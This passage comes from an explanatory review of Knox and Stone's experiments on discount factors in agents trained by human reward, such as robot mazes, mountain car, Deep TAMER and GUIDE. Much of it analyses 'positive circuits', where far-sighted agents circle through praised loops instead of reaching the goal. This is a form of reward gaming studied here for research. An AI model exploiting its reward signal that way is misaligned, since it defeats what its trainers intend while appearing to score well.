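The tests were Fisher's exact tests, which calculate how often chance alone would split successes and failures between two groups at least as unevenly as observed. Comparing γ = 0 with γ = 1 gave p = 0.0006. Comparing 0 with 0.9 gave p = 0.0325, and comparing 0 with 0.7 gave p = 0.4444, which is no evidence of a difference.

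The groups are so small that the experiment can distinguish the extreme discount factors but little else. The same test, applied to the counts in the table, gives p = 0.15 for 0.7 versus 0.9 and p = 0.30 for 0.9 versus 1. A success rate of 7 out of 8 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 47% to nearly 100%. The results therefore support a discount factor well below 1 for this maze, but they don't show that 0 is better than 0.7. The perfect score at γ = 0 may be partly luck, since a later group of 20 trainers with the same setting did worse, though not significantly.

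The difference between γ = 0 and γ = 1 is much firmer, even allowing for the excluded trainers. The groups at 0.99 and 1 each lost three trainers, while the group at 0 lost none. If all three missing robots at γ = 1 had succeeded, the success rates would be 10 out of 10 at γ = 0 and 4 out of 10 at γ = 1, and p would still be about 0.01.

### What the trainers did at each discount factor

All ten trainers at γ = 0 gave more reward than punishment in total. At γ = 0.7, five of the eight did, two gave more punishment, and one gave equal amounts. At γ = 0.99 and 1, most gave more punishment than reward, which earlier studies had not found. Across all five groups, two thirds of the trainers gave more reward than punishment.

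Knox and Stone suggest that the successful trainers at high discount factors were more negative because generous trainers fail there and because the robot's behaviour leads people to change how they reward it. The first reason can't fully explain the pattern, since the ratio of positive to negative reward fell as γ rose among all trainers (a rank correlation of −0.54), not only among those whose robots reached the goal (−0.76). Since trainers were assigned to robots at random, the robots' behaviour must have changed how people rewarded them. A trainer in the γ = 0.9 group reported that the reward key had little effect and that "Only [the punishment] key stroke worked."

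Within each discount-factor group, the robots that never reached the goal were those whose trainers had the highest ratios of positive to negative reward. At each discount factor, Knox and Stone could draw a line with all these robots above it and all the others below, and the line was lower at higher γ. (At γ = 0 every robot succeeded, so the line there separates nothing, and at 0.7 there was at most one complete failure.) This is evidence against the explanation that trainers gave more negative reward at high γ only because the robots behaved badly. If trainers had only been reacting to performance, the robots that never reached the goal should have had the most punishment.

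Because the maze is small, Knox and Stone could also search each final reward model for loops with a positive total. They found at least one in 35 of the 42 models, including half of those from trainers who gave more punishment than reward. Each model covers 120 combinations of a square and a move, and a far-sighted robot can exploit a single positive loop among them, so even a trainer who is strict overall can create one. The seven trainers whose models had no such loop all gave less than 0.63 units of reward per unit of punishment.

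None of those seven was in the γ = 0 group, so all ten robots in that group had positive circuits in their reward models. All ten still reached the goal five times, which is the study's most direct evidence that positive circuits do little harm to a short-sighted agent. The evidence that they harm far-sighted agents is less direct, because Knox and Stone varied the discount factor but did not control how positive the trainers were. They call the positive circuits problem a "speculative explanation" for the decline.

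Some failures at γ = 1 may also come from old values that were slow to fade. Suppose the reward model predicts 0.5 for walking into a certain wall. At γ = 1, the value of that square rises by 0.5 with each update. With 40 updates per move, it rises by 20 per move and reaches 200 after ten moves. If the trainer then punishes the robot until the best loop left in the maze loses 0.1 per move, the value falls by only 0.1 per update, or 4 per move. The robot would keep avoiding the goal for about 50 moves, a sixth of the session, after the last positive loop had disappeared. Slow fading can't explain the failures at γ = 0.9, where 40 updates shrink an old value to 1.5% of its size within a single move, yet half of the robots in that group still reached the goal fewer than five times.

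Knox and Stone concluded that low discount factors give the best task performance in episodic tasks with a goal. They suspected that γ = 0 would be best in most episodic tasks, but said this needed more analysis. They added that different key values, instructions or algorithms might change the results.

### Other ways to deal with positive circuits

Besides lowering the discount factor, a designer could stop an agent from circling by subtracting a fixed amount from each reward the trainer gives, large enough to make every reward negative. No loop could then have a positive total, and a far-sighted agent would do best to finish as soon as possible.

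But the agent would then hurry towards any ending, good or bad. Suppose every move earns a reward of −1, the goal is 19 moves away, and a robot can also end the episode by falling down a staircase three moves away. At γ = 1, reaching the goal brings a total reward of −19 and falling brings −3, so the robot falls unless the trainer adds a penalty of at least 16 for falling. Knox and Stone therefore rejected this remedy, which works only if the designer knows beforehand that every ending is a goal, and which takes away the trainer's power to decide which endings are good.

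It can fail even when every terminal state is a goal. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) shows that an agent that receives only negative rewards may never go to a goal it could reach if it discounts those rewards. For example, suppose waiting gives a reward of −1 per move, while going to the goal gives −3 per move for five moves. At γ = 0.9, waiting forever totals −10 and going to the goal totals −12.3, so the agent waits. At γ = 0.99, the totals are −100 and −14.7, so it goes to the goal. The discount factor therefore needs to be high when rewards are negative, rather than low as it does when they are positive.

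A cruder version is to learn from punishment alone. Many systems that read a person's reactions from brain signals do something like this, because they detect only the response to a perceived mistake. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) acknowledges that leaving out positive feedback prevents positive circuits. But people use praise and punishment differently, so omitting praise also discards information, which may make complex tasks harder to learn.

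Eggers and colleagues tried to correct the praise instead. Their version of TAMER tracks how well the user's feedback agrees with a coded reward, and when agreement drops too low, it randomly turns some praise into punishment. They tested it in a small grid game where two thirds of the feedback was positive. Ordinary TAMER never scored above −18, while the modified version did better but stayed below zero for all ten episodes. The method needs a coded reward to recognise undeserved praise, and a designer who has one could train the agent on it directly. It also addresses a different fault, because TAMER uses γ = 0 and so circles only when the trainer has rated the wrong move highest in square after square.

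Knox and Stone also doubted that asking trainers to be more careful would work. Trainers would have to make sure that no loop anywhere in the task had a positive total reward, which Knox and Stone thought might be "severely unnatural". Their own data support this, since only seven of 42 people managed it, and most of those seven had a robot that gave them reason to be strict.

Another possibility is to leave the trainer's reward alone and give the agent a reward of a at every step after the task ends, forever. Finishing would then be worth a further a/(1−γ) from that point on. If a were at least as large as c, this would make up for the loop the agent gave up, at any γ below 1. Knox and Stone consider this more realistic than a reward of zero, since an animal that finishes one activity is usually free to find reward in another. But a is hard to choose because the right value depends on how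 generous the trainer is. If a is too small, the agent still circles, and if it is too large, any ending becomes attractive, including failure.

In their next experiment, they sent the robot back to the start when it reached the goal and let it keep collecting reward, so the value of reaching the goal was the reward the robot could expect from another run. They didn't test a fixed reward for reaching the goal.

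## 2013: far-sighted learning works once the task never ends

Knox and Stone ended their 2012 paper by proposing to connect the end of each run through the maze to the start of the next, and they did so in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (2013). The maze and the goal stayed the same, but a robot that reached the goal now went back to the start and kept earning reward. Of the 23 people who trained a robot with γ = 0.99 this way, 19 got it to the goal five times, compared with at most three of seven when the task ended at the goal. As far as Knox and Stone knew, nobody had consistently trained a far-sighted agent by human reward before.

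### Why sending the robot back to the start helps

In the continuing maze, reaching the goal no longer ends the robot's chance to collect praise. Knox and Stone describe this goal as "a gateway to more opportunity to accrue reward".

Suppose a trainer gives +1 for every step towards the goal and nothing for other moves, and a robot with γ = 0.99 stands next to the goal. Stepping back and forth forever has a return of about 50. In the episodic maze, entering the goal has a return of only 1, so the robot stays outside. In the continuing maze, the robot enters the goal because it gets 1 for entering and 1 for every move of every later run, for a return of 100.

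In the continuing version, a trainer's overall generosity also doesn't affect the robot's choices. If a trainer adds a constant k to every reward, the value of every square rises by k/(1−γ). The robot's score for each move, R(s, a) + γV(s′), rises by k + γk/(1−γ) = k/(1−γ), so the moves keep the same ranking.

If a trainer adds k to every reward in an episodic task, the return of a run that ends after N moves rises by only k(1−γᴺ)/(1−γ). The table shows this rise in the episodic maze for k = 1.

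| γ | If the robot finishes in 1 move | If it finishes in 19 moves | If it never finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 8.6 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 17.4 | 100 |
| 1 | 1 | 19 | infinite |

In the continuing maze, every policy gains the amount in the last column, whether or not it leads to the goal.

Maze tasks commonly give either −1 for every move except the one that reaches the goal, or +1 only for reaching the goal. The two rewards differ by a constant 1 on every move, so they lead to the same policy in a continuing task with γ below 1. In an episodic task with γ = 1, only the first favours the shortest path.

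Real trainers praise some moves more than others instead of adding a constant, so a loop of well-praised moves can still beat the route to the goal. With γ close to 1, the comparison depends on average reward per move. In the episodic maze, any loop with an average above zero can keep a robot with such a high γ from the goal, but in the continuing maze the loop has to earn more per move than a complete run does. If a run earns 0.6 per move, a loop that earns 0.5 does no harm, but one that earns 0.7 does. Knox and Stone became more cautious about this, writing in 2013 that positive reward "should not" cause the same problem in continuing tasks and in 2014 that it "may not".

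Knox and Stone point out that the continuing maze is equivalent to an episodic one that keeps rewarding the agent after the end, with those rewards set so that finishing is worth as much as a fresh start. The trainer's own rewards determine the right amount, so the designer doesn't have to guess it. At γ = 0.99, a fresh start is worth about 50 if the trainer gives an average of 0.5 per move, and about 100 if the average is 1.

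One drawback is that failures also matter less if they lead back to the start, because they no longer cut off future reward. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, trained simulated robots to move forward as fast as possible, using a coded reward. A robot that was about to fall went back to its starting position and lost 10 points. With one algorithm, a humanoid robot trained on the continuing version earned 8.0 per step and needed about 164 resets in 10,000 steps. When trained as if each fall ended the task, it earned 6.2 per step and needed 1.4 resets. The continuing version is therefore better for a designer who wants high total reward than for one who wants to avoid falls. This problem could not occur in Knox and Stone's maze, because the robot could return to the start only through the goal.

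### How VI-TAMER plans

Knox and Stone used the same VI-TAMER program as in 2012. It replans about 40 times per move, so a poor result at γ = 0.99 should be due to the learning objective rather than to the agent not yet having learned to maximise it.

The program gives each move a label of 0, adds the move's share of any key press that follows, then uses the label to correct its model of human reward. If the trainer ignores a move, the label stays at 0 and the program still learns from it, so silence counts as a reward of zero, unlike in the 2009 version of TAMER. The model's predictions of praise therefore fade when the trainer stops praising. The model has almost separate entries for each square, so feedback in one square affects its neighbours only slightly.

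The sweeps make planning fast. If the model predicts reward only at the goal, each sweep carries that reward's value back by at least one square, so the value reaches the start within 19 sweeps, or 0.38 seconds. The robot can use it on its next move.

Even so, the robot can be slow to respond to its trainer. At γ = 0.99, up to two thirds of an outdated value can remain after the 40 sweeps between two moves. This matters less in the continuing maze, because an error that all squares share cancels out when the robot compares moves. In the episodic maze, the goal's value is fixed at zero, so if the other squares are all overvalued, the robot avoids the goal until the error fades. Some of the improvement at γ = 0.99 in the continuing maze may therefore come from the robot responding to its trainer sooner.

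VI-TAMER also needs a model of the task and few enough states that it can update them all. In the same paper, an agent that mostly updated nearby squares did much worse.

For agents that learn values gradually from experience, adding a constant to every reward can also make the best policy much harder to find, even though it doesn't change which policy is best. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, give the example of three states in a circle, where one move of each lap earns 3 and the other two earn nothing. At γ = 0.8, the states are worth 6.15, 3.93 and 4.92. At γ = 0.99, they are worth 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. Only the differences between values matter for choosing actions, and at γ = 0.99 an error of 2% in one value is enough to hide them.

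Wan and colleagues measured the effect by adding 100 to every reward in 15 continuing tasks, using four standard algorithms on each. Performance fell in 59 of the 60 combinations, sometimes below that of random actions. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 also hurt performance in most cases. Naik and colleagues propose that the agent estimate its average reward and subtract it from each reward, which kept added constants from affecting their learners. In principle, this could also correct for a generous trainer. VI-TAMER didn't need this correction because it stored a separate value for each square and calculated the values from a map.

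### The experiment with 107 trainers

Knox and Stone recruited 25 people for each of the five discount factors and kept 20 to 23 per group. As in 2012, the trainers had to lead a thirsty robot frog to water. Those whose robots finished in the better half earned 25% more. Training lasted until the robot had reached the goal ten times or made 450 moves. For the comparison with 2012, Knox and Stone counted only the first five runs and the first 300 moves.

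Success rates were similar at every discount factor below 1 and highest at γ = 0.99. Knox and Stone published the rates as a bar chart, but three of the counts can be worked out from their later tests, including 14 of 20 robots at γ = 0.9, 19 of 23 at γ = 0.99 and 12 of 23 at γ = 1. The difference closest to significance was between 0.99 and 1 (p = 0.057). The experiment shows that a high discount factor no longer ruins training, but it doesn't show that far-sighted robots learn the route better, because comparing 0.9 with 0.99 gives p = 0.47.

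At γ = 0.99, the 2012 experiment had between one and three successes out of seven, and the strength of the evidence for an improvement in 2013 depends on the exact count. Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.002 for one success and p = 0.06 for three. The two experiments also used different people at different times, but better trainers are unlikely to explain the rise. A robot at γ = 0 ignores future reward, so it behaves the same in both versions of the maze, and the success rate at γ = 0 was lower in 2013 than in 2012, though not significantly (p = 0.29). Knox and Stone also repeated the 2013 γ = 0.99 condition with 22 new trainers and got similar results. Half of those robots first reached the goal within 70 moves.

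About half of the robots succeeded with γ = 1, which designers avoid in continuing tasks because the returns are infinite. VI-TAMER never calculates an infinite return, since each sweep adds only one more step of reward, and the differences in value between squares can still guide the robot to the goal.

In 2012, the robots that never reached the goal had the most generous trainers in their group. In the continuing maze, successful robots tended to get more praise relative to punishment, presumably because people praised robots that did well. The correlation was strong at γ = 0, 0.7 and 0.9 (above 0.59 in each group) and weak but positive at 0.99 and 1. Successful trainers also no longer had to be stricter at higher discount factors, as long as γ was below 1 (ρ = −0.06, p = 0.66). With the γ = 1 group included, this second correlation was significant (ρ = −0.32).

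These results fit the argument about added constants but don't test it directly, because Knox and Stone did not control how generous the trainers were. The results also don't settle which discount factor below 1 to use, since all of them worked about equally well for teaching the route.

### Teaching a policy and teaching a goal

A trainer can use reward to teach a policy or the goal behind it. At γ = 0, as with TAMER, the trainer can teach only a policy. Knox and Stone say this forces the trainer to "micromanage" the agent.

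With γ near 1, a trainer can use reward to teach either a goal or a policy. To teach only the goal, the trainer could give +1 for reaching it and 0 for everything else. The robot would then have to find its own route, which it can do if it has a map. To teach only a policy, the trainer could give +1 for every move they would have made and −1 for every other move.

A high discount factor thus lets a trainer teach a goal, but the trainer may not do so. Many trainers in the experiment said they had rewarded moves they agreed with and punished the rest, or done something close to that. Knox and Stone therefore tested what the robots had learned, rather than assuming that human reward contains information about the goal.

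### Tests away from the taught path

They gave two new problems to the robots that had reached the goal five times within 300 moves. Each robot used everything it had learned in up to ten runs.

In the off-path test, each robot started from each of ten squares off the shortest path and had fewer than 100 moves to reach the goal. Some robots had never visited some of these squares. Robots with higher discount factors reached the goal more often, and at γ = 0.99, 18 of the 19 reached it from all ten squares.

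A short-sighted robot has little to guide it in an unfamiliar square, where the model predicts about the same reward for every move. It may keep walking into a wall, since no trainer is there to correct it. A far-sighted robot can plan a way back to squares where it expects reward.

In the blocked-path test, Knox and Stone put an obstacle on the shortest path, two squares below the goal. They also set the predicted reward to 0 for the two moves that used to lead into that square. Otherwise a robot might have pushed against the obstacle forever because it had earned praise for moving there.

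| γ | Robots tested | Robots that reached the goal despite the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.7 | not reported | 0 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 19 | 9 |
| 1 | 12 | 1 |

Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.02 for γ = 0.99 versus 0.9 and p = 0.046 for 0.99 versus 1. The differences are probably real, but even at 0.99 more than half of the robots failed. They had all learned the usual route, so success on that route poorly predicts what a robot will do when something changes.

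An example shows why a discount factor of 0.99 might succeed where 0.9 fails. Suppose the trainer has given +1 for each step along the usual path and nothing for other moves. From in front of the obstacle, the robot can take a detour of 10 unrewarded moves to the goal, after which it returns to the start and earns 1 for each of the 16 moves back to the obstacle. Or it can step back and forth on the path and earn 1 on every second move.

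| γ | Return from taking the detour on every run | Return from stepping back and forth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.0 | 4.7 |
| 0.99 | 58 | 50 |

The robot goes around the obstacle at γ = 0.99 but not at γ = 0.9, where the rewards beyond the detour are discounted too heavily to justify it.

In this example the trainer never singled out the goal. The robot heads for it because it leads back to the start, where the robot can get more praise. A robot could pass the off-path test for a similar reason, by returning to the praised path and following it to the end. The tests therefore can't distinguish a robot that learned the goal from one that learned where it gets praise and uses the map to get there, although Knox and Stone conclude that robots with higher discount factors learn about the goal itself. The distinction would matter if reaching the goal no longer led back to the praised path.

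Knox and Stone also warn that the robots may not have had equal experience of the ten off-path squares. If robots with a high discount factor wandered more during training, their trainers had more chances to reward moves there, and better feedback could explain part of the result. The same could be true of the squares along the detour. Training all the reward models on a single record of moves and key presses, and varying only γ afterwards, would remove this difference. But it would also bring back the weakness of the mountain car experiment, in which the trainers had taught an agent with a different discount factor.

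### The trainer's workload and the limits of the trainer's knowledge

A robot with γ = 0 can reach the goal from anywhere in the maze only if the reward model ranks the right move highest in all 29 non-goal squares. If an obstacle changes the best move in some of them, the trainer has to teach those squares again. In the blocked-path test, nine robots with γ = 0.99 found another way without new feedback. Far-sighted learning can therefore save the trainer work both during and after training.

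In principle, a trainer could teach a far-sighted robot the goal with a single reward. But the robot has to reach the goal to earn that reward, and until it does, nothing in its reward model leads it there. Trainers therefore still have a reason to guide the robot along the way.

Demonstration can provide some of this guidance. *Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration* (2019) describes a TAMER agent that learns a reward function from a person's demonstration in a grid world, then continues learning from human reward. It needed fewer moves to reach an optimal policy than an agent without the demonstration, and the difference was largest at γ = 0.99. The agent with the demonstration also needed fewer runs to reach an optimal policy as γ rose from 0 to 0.99.

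Knox and Stone also suggest that an agent could learn to do a task much better than its trainer. At γ = 0 this is unlikely except by luck, because the agent learns only which moves the trainer approves of. A far-sighted agent that has learned the goal can look for a better route. The overview of the 2013 paper states that such learning leads to policies beyond those the trainer knows, but the 2014 article says only that it has the potential to. Neither test measured whether agents outperformed their trainers. Every trainer had steered the robot to the water three times before teaching it, so most of them probably already knew a short route. The nearest evidence is from the blocked-path test, where the robots found detours that their trainers had not set out to teach.

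Whether an agent can surpass its trainer also depends on how the trainer gives reward. Suppose the trainer knows only a 25-move route to the goal, but the robot's map also contains a 19-move route. If the trainer gives +1 for each move along the longer route and nothing elsewhere, a robot with γ = 0.99 keeps to that route, because any shortcut includes moves that earn nothing. If the trainer gives +1 only at the goal, the longer route is worth 3.5 and the shorter one 4.8, so the robot takes the shorter route.

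## 2013 to 2026: harder tasks and the choices of later systems

Far-sighted learning worked in the continuing maze partly because the maze was small. VI-TAMER could recalculate the values of all 30 squares about 40 times between moves, which no program can do in a large task. When Knox and Stone replaced these full sweeps with a method that also suits larger tasks, the far-sighted robot became much harder to teach. Most later designers of agents that learn from live human reward set γ to 0, although one prominent system from 2024 uses 0.99.

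### Why local updates trap a far-sighted agent

In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues had people train an agent to play Infinite Mario, a version of the video game Super Mario Bros. The game represents the screen as a grid of 16 by 21 tiles with 14 possible values each, which allows about 10³⁸⁵ different screens. Only a tiny fraction of them can occur in play, but that still leaves far too many states to update one by one.

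Programs for large tasks therefore spend most of their updates on states the agent can soon reach. Q-learning and Monte Carlo tree search (a family of planning methods used to play Go) both do this. This usually makes sense, because an agent will probably spend more time in nearby states than in distant ones.

A high γ can trap an agent that learns from human reward. Every square's value starts at zero. Trainers mostly give positive reward, so a square's value tends to rise when the agent updates it, and squares it hasn't updated look worse. The agent therefore stays among the squares it knows, and further updates raise their values even more.

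Suppose the reward model predicts 0.5 each time the robot walks into a certain wall. At γ = 0.99, doing so forever is worth 50. If the program updates every square in full sweeps, the next square is worth 49.5 even if nobody has ever rewarded a move there, because the robot could step back and keep walking into the wall. Praise of about 1 for leaving is then enough to draw the robot away. If the program has never updated the next square, its value is 0, and the praise would have to exceed 50.

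The trainer can't easily correct this, because trainers only reward moves the robot makes. As Knox and Stone point out, the robot has to reach the goal to learn about the rewards that might have led it there. A robot with γ = 0 avoids this problem because it ignores the values of other squares.

### The local-update experiment

Knox and Stone tested local updates with a program that plans by simulating paths of 40 moves from the robot's current square. It updates only the moves on those paths and favours moves that look good or that it has rarely tried. They recruited 26 trainers for each of three groups, all with γ = 0.99, and kept 18 to 22 per group. Training ended after ten runs to the goal or 450 moves.

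In the continuing maze, the median robot with full sweeps first reached the goal after 70 moves, and the median robot with local updates after 250. Robots with local updates were also much less likely to reach the goal ten times (p = 0.0001).

The local program made a median of 589 updates per move, compared with about 4,800 for the full sweeps. Knox and Stone doubt that this explains the result. The robot has four possible moves in each square, so a program four times as fast could search less than one move deeper.

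They also replayed four recorded training sessions through both programs. Although both learned from the same moves and key presses, the local program often left distant squares at their starting value of zero. This confirms that the values differ as the explanation requires, but doesn't prove that the difference caused the failures.

The third group used local updates in the episodic maze and did about as poorly as the local group in the continuing maze (p > 0.49 on every measure). Ending the task at the goal still seemed to do harm. Of the robots that completed a run by the shortest route early on, seven of nine later got worse in the episodic maze, compared with four of 11 in the continuing one (p = 0.09). More generous trainers also had less success in the episodic maze, but not in the continuing one. Knox and Stone suspect that the episodic maze made up for this harm because a trainer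 can succeed there by punishing every move.

One remedy is to start the reward model with high predictions, so that unfamiliar moves look attractive. But the robot would then try many moves that go against the trainer's feedback and would seem unable to learn. Knox and Stone suggest starting from an estimate of the trainer's average reward instead, but they did not test this.

The demonstrations in *Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration* address the same problem by making the reward model favour the route to the goal from the start. They reduced the feedback the agent needed, but the only trainer was one of the paper's authors, who gave more punishment than reward at every discount factor. Without a demonstration, 75% to 82% of the feedback was negative. Ordinary trainers usually give more reward than punishment, and since positive reward causes the problem,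 the method may work differently for them.

### Mountain car as a continuing task

Knox and Stone also repeated their mountain car analysis with a continuing task, in which the car returned to a starting position when it reached the top of the hill. They reused the 19 frozen reward models from 2012 and the same learning program, which updates values only along the car's actual path.

Making the task continuing improved performance at every discount factor from 0.3 upwards, by 4.7 steps per run at γ = 0.3 and 153.3 steps at γ = 0.99. But performance still fell steadily above γ = 0.7 and was especially poor above 0.9. The best average result, at γ = 0.7, was only 8.4 steps better than at γ = 0, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.25).

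Local updates are one likely reason for the decline. Another is that trainers may have given more praise per step while the car rocked than during the rest of the drive, which makes a loop attractive even in a continuing task. A discount factor of 0.7 did at least as well as 0, even though the recorded trainers had taught an agent with γ = 0.

### A maze with a pit

In Knox and Stone's earlier tasks, only success ended a run. They then added a pit to the maze, closer to the start than the goal was, and told trainers to keep the robot out of it. Reaching either the pit or the goal ended the run in the episodic version and sent the robot back to the start in the continuing version. Because the pit was the nearest way to end a run, a trainer in the episodic maze could no longer succeed by punishing every move.

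All four groups used γ = 0.99, and each had 14 to 16 trainers. Knox and Stone compared how many robots reached the goal at least ten times, how many runs the robots finished, and how soon they first reached the goal.

| Comparison | Group that did better | p for ten goals | p for runs finished | p for time to first goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing or episodic, with full sweeps | Continuing | < 0.0001 | 0.002 | 0.013 |
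| Full sweeps or local updates, continuing | Full sweeps | 0.26 | 0.057 | 0.026 |
| Full sweeps or local updates, episodic | Local updates | 0.037 | 0.062 | 0.52 |
| Continuing or episodic, with local updates | No clear difference | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

The continuing task with full sweeps again gave the best results, so the earlier findings don't depend on a maze where every ending is good. Knox and Stone had expected the pit to widen the gap between the continuing and episodic tasks for robots with local updates, but it did not.

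In the episodic maze, the robots with the worse planner did better. Knox and Stone suggest that these robots were less likely to find the circuits of positive reward that would have kept them from the goal. In their words, "failing to achieve an undesirable objective can be better than achieving it". The evidence is weak, since only one of the three tests gives p < 0.05, and one such result among the table's 12 tests could be chance. The reasoning still holds, because if an agent's objective favours circling, improving its planner may only make it better at circling.

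### The 2015 recommendation

The article that reports these studies appeared in print in 2015 and ends with advice for designers. If a trainer might want to teach a task with a goal, the agent "should either learn myopically or experience the task as continuing", even if treating the task as episodic would be more natural. Knox and Stone recommended short-sighted learning for the applications of the time, where local updates were probably unavoidable, and far-sighted learning for research aimed at making learning from human reward more powerful and general. They expected the greatest future gains to come from far-sighted learning.

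The advice for applications has less direct support than the rest. In the local-update and pit experiments, all the live trainers taught robots with γ = 0.99. These experiments therefore show that far-sighted learning became harder, but not that γ = 0 would have done better. The mountain car analysis is the only comparison of discount factors under local updates, and it used recordings of trainers instead of live ones.

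### Errors in the reward model

There is a more general reason to prefer a lower discount factor, which applies even to a perfect planner. The agent plans with a model of the trainer's reward, and the model's mistakes add up over time. If each prediction is wrong by at most e, the return that the agent calculates for a policy can be wrong by as much as

e + γe + γ²e + … = e/(1−γ)

With e = 0.1, the largest possible error rises from 0.1 at γ = 0 to 1 at γ = 0.9 and 10 at γ = 0.99.

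The error gets this large only if the model is wrong in the same direction at every step. Random errors partly cancel out, and in a continuing task an error that is the same for every move doesn't affect the choice. But an agent that looks for the highest predicted return tends to choose paths where the model overestimates the return.

Suppose the robot comes to a fork where the trainer would give +1 for going left and no reward for anything else. The model predicts the rewards on the left correctly but wrongly predicts 0.1 for every later move on the right. The right side then seems to be worth 0.1γ/(1−γ), which is 0.9 at γ = 0.9 and 9.9 at γ = 0.99. The left side is worth 1, so the robot makes the wrong choice only when γ is above about 0.91.

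A lower γ also makes the agent ignore distant rewards that the model predicts correctly. If the only real reward is +1 at a goal 19 moves away, and reaching it leads back to the start, the route to the goal is worth 4.8 at γ = 0.99 but only 0.17 at γ = 0.9. If the model also falsely predicts a reward of 0.03 per move in some loop, the loop seems to be worth 0.3 at γ = 0.9, so the agent chooses it over the goal. At γ = 0.99 the loop seems to be worth 3, so the agent still heads for the goal. A shorter horizon therefore helps most when the trainer rewards moves as they happen. A longer horizon becomes safer as the model improves.

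Errors in predicting what actions do can be worse than errors in predicting reward. Knox and Stone gave their robot an exact map, but agents in larger tasks often have to learn one. If an agent predicts each next state correctly 98% of the time and never recovers from a mistake, its predictions are right 82% of the time at ten steps ahead and 13% at 100 steps.

Models of human reward probably contain substantial errors, because people are inconsistent. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) examined ratings from 50 people who had trained agents live in three games. They found near-identical moments, at least 100 steps apart, that the same person had rated very differently. They attribute this to people first rewarding an agent for exploring and later expecting it to head straight for the goal. A model trained on the whole session as if the standard had stayed the same will be wrong about at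 least some of it. Ji and Chen show the inconsistency with plots and example images, so the typical size of the error is unknown.

### Systems that kept γ at 0

*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017), the first major extension of TAMER, improved its reward model rather than making the agent look further ahead. It used a deep neural network to predict the trainer's feedback from the screen images of the Atari game Bowling. The agent still takes the action with the highest predicted feedback, so γ is 0 in effect. The program stores each piece of feedback and learns from it repeatedly, which γ = 0 makes easier because the stored labels never change. After 15 minutes of feedback, the agent played better than humans. Several earlier deep reinforcement learning programs had scored between 35 and 70 out of 270 after days of training.

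Deep TAMER is less short-sighted than its discount factor suggests. It applies each signal to everything the agent did between 0.2 and 4 seconds earlier, while the maze program applied signals only to actions from the previous 0.4 seconds. Praise for the result of a roll can therefore be credited to the actions that led to it, as long as the result appears within a few seconds.

Trainers often taught the agent to score higher than they could themselves. An agent with γ = 0 can therefore play better than its trainer, provided the trainer can recognise good play.

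*DQN-TAMER* (Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2018) combines two learners. One predicts the trainer's immediate feedback, as Deep TAMER does, and the other learns the long-term value of the game's reward. The agent takes the action with the highest weighted sum of the two. The weight on the predicted feedback is multiplied by 0.9999 at each step, so it falls to about 37% of its starting value after 10,000 steps. As a result, the trainer guides learning early on, and the agent's actions eventually depend on the game's reward.

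This design lets the agent look ahead without summing human reward over time. Arakawa and colleagues compared it with a program that added the feedback to the game's reward and learned from the total. With simulated trainers in a small maze, adding the feedback helped when it arrived immediately, but the program did no better than one without a trainer when the feedback arrived up to two steps late. DQN-TAMER handled the delay, but it also spread each signal over recent actions, so the result doesn't show that its short-sighted use of feedback was the reason.

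Li and colleagues chose γ = 0 for their Mario study at a science museum in Amsterdam. The 561 participants, aged 6 to 72, trained agents with key presses for up to 15 minutes while a camera recorded their faces. In a trial before the study, the first author trained agents that reached 120 points in 12 games. A standard reinforcement learning program needed about 500 games to match that. A more elaborate one needed about 50, and reached 149 points after 300 games. Short-sighted learning from a person was much faster but did not give the best final result, and speed matters more in a 15-minute session.

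In *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning*, Knierim, Jain and colleagues (2024) recorded 14 people teaching a simulated robot by saying only "yes" or "no", and later trained a program with γ = 0 on the recordings. During the sessions, a second participant who did not know the task secretly steered the robot. The teachers still said "yes" significantly more often than "no" overall, so people's preference for positive feedback is not just a reaction to short-sighted programs. But 13 of the 14 said "no" more loudly or with more energy than "yes". If volume expresses strength, counting only the words makes the feedback look more positive than the teachers meant.

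### GUIDE and the return of γ = 0.99

The clearest exception is GUIDE, which Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) tested with 50 trainers. A trainer rates the agent continuously by moving the mouse over a window, which gives a number between −1 and 1 at every step. The program adds this number to the game's reward and learns from the total with γ = 0.99. After ten minutes, a model of the trainer's ratings replaces the trainer.

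Two of the three tasks were searches through a maze, one for a treasure and one for an opponent that runs away. GUIDE's success rate in these tasks was up to 40 percentage points higher than that of an improved Deep TAMER. Deep TAMER received only the human feedback, while GUIDE also learned from the game's reward, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the discount factor. GUIDE also did up to 30% better than the same learning algorithm without a trainer, which shows that human reward can help a far-sighted agent.

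The game's reward probably keeps positive circuits from causing trouble in these tasks, even though they end at the goal. It gives −1 for every step and +10 for reaching the target, and the trainer's rating can add at most 1 per step. A loop can therefore never earn more than zero in total, and it earns zero only if the trainer gives the highest possible rating at every step. Knox and Stone saw a danger that all-negative reward would make an agent hurry towards a bad ending, but this doesn't arise in GUIDE's searches because the only ending available to the agent is reaching the target.

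The episodes are also short, at most 15 seconds each. Ji and Chen's description of the data implies about two ratings per second. If each rating covers one step, an episode has about 30 steps, and a reward at the end keeps 74% of its value when discounted back to the start. GUIDE therefore discounts little within an episode, but the time limit keeps the agent from collecting praise for long. In the third task, a version of Bowling, every game has exactly ten rolls, so the agent can't prolong it.

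Pref-GUIDE uses the same 50 training sessions but turns the ratings into comparisons between moments at most a few seconds apart. Ji and Chen responded to inconsistent feedback by improving the reward model rather than shortening the horizon. They do not report a discount factor.

| System | Task | Trainer's signal | γ for human reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep TAMER (Warnell and colleagues) | Atari Bowling | Positive or negative feedback | 0 |
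| DQN-TAMER (Arakawa and colleagues) | Maze, taxi game, robot car | Simulated feedback or facial expressions, plus a coded reward | 0 |
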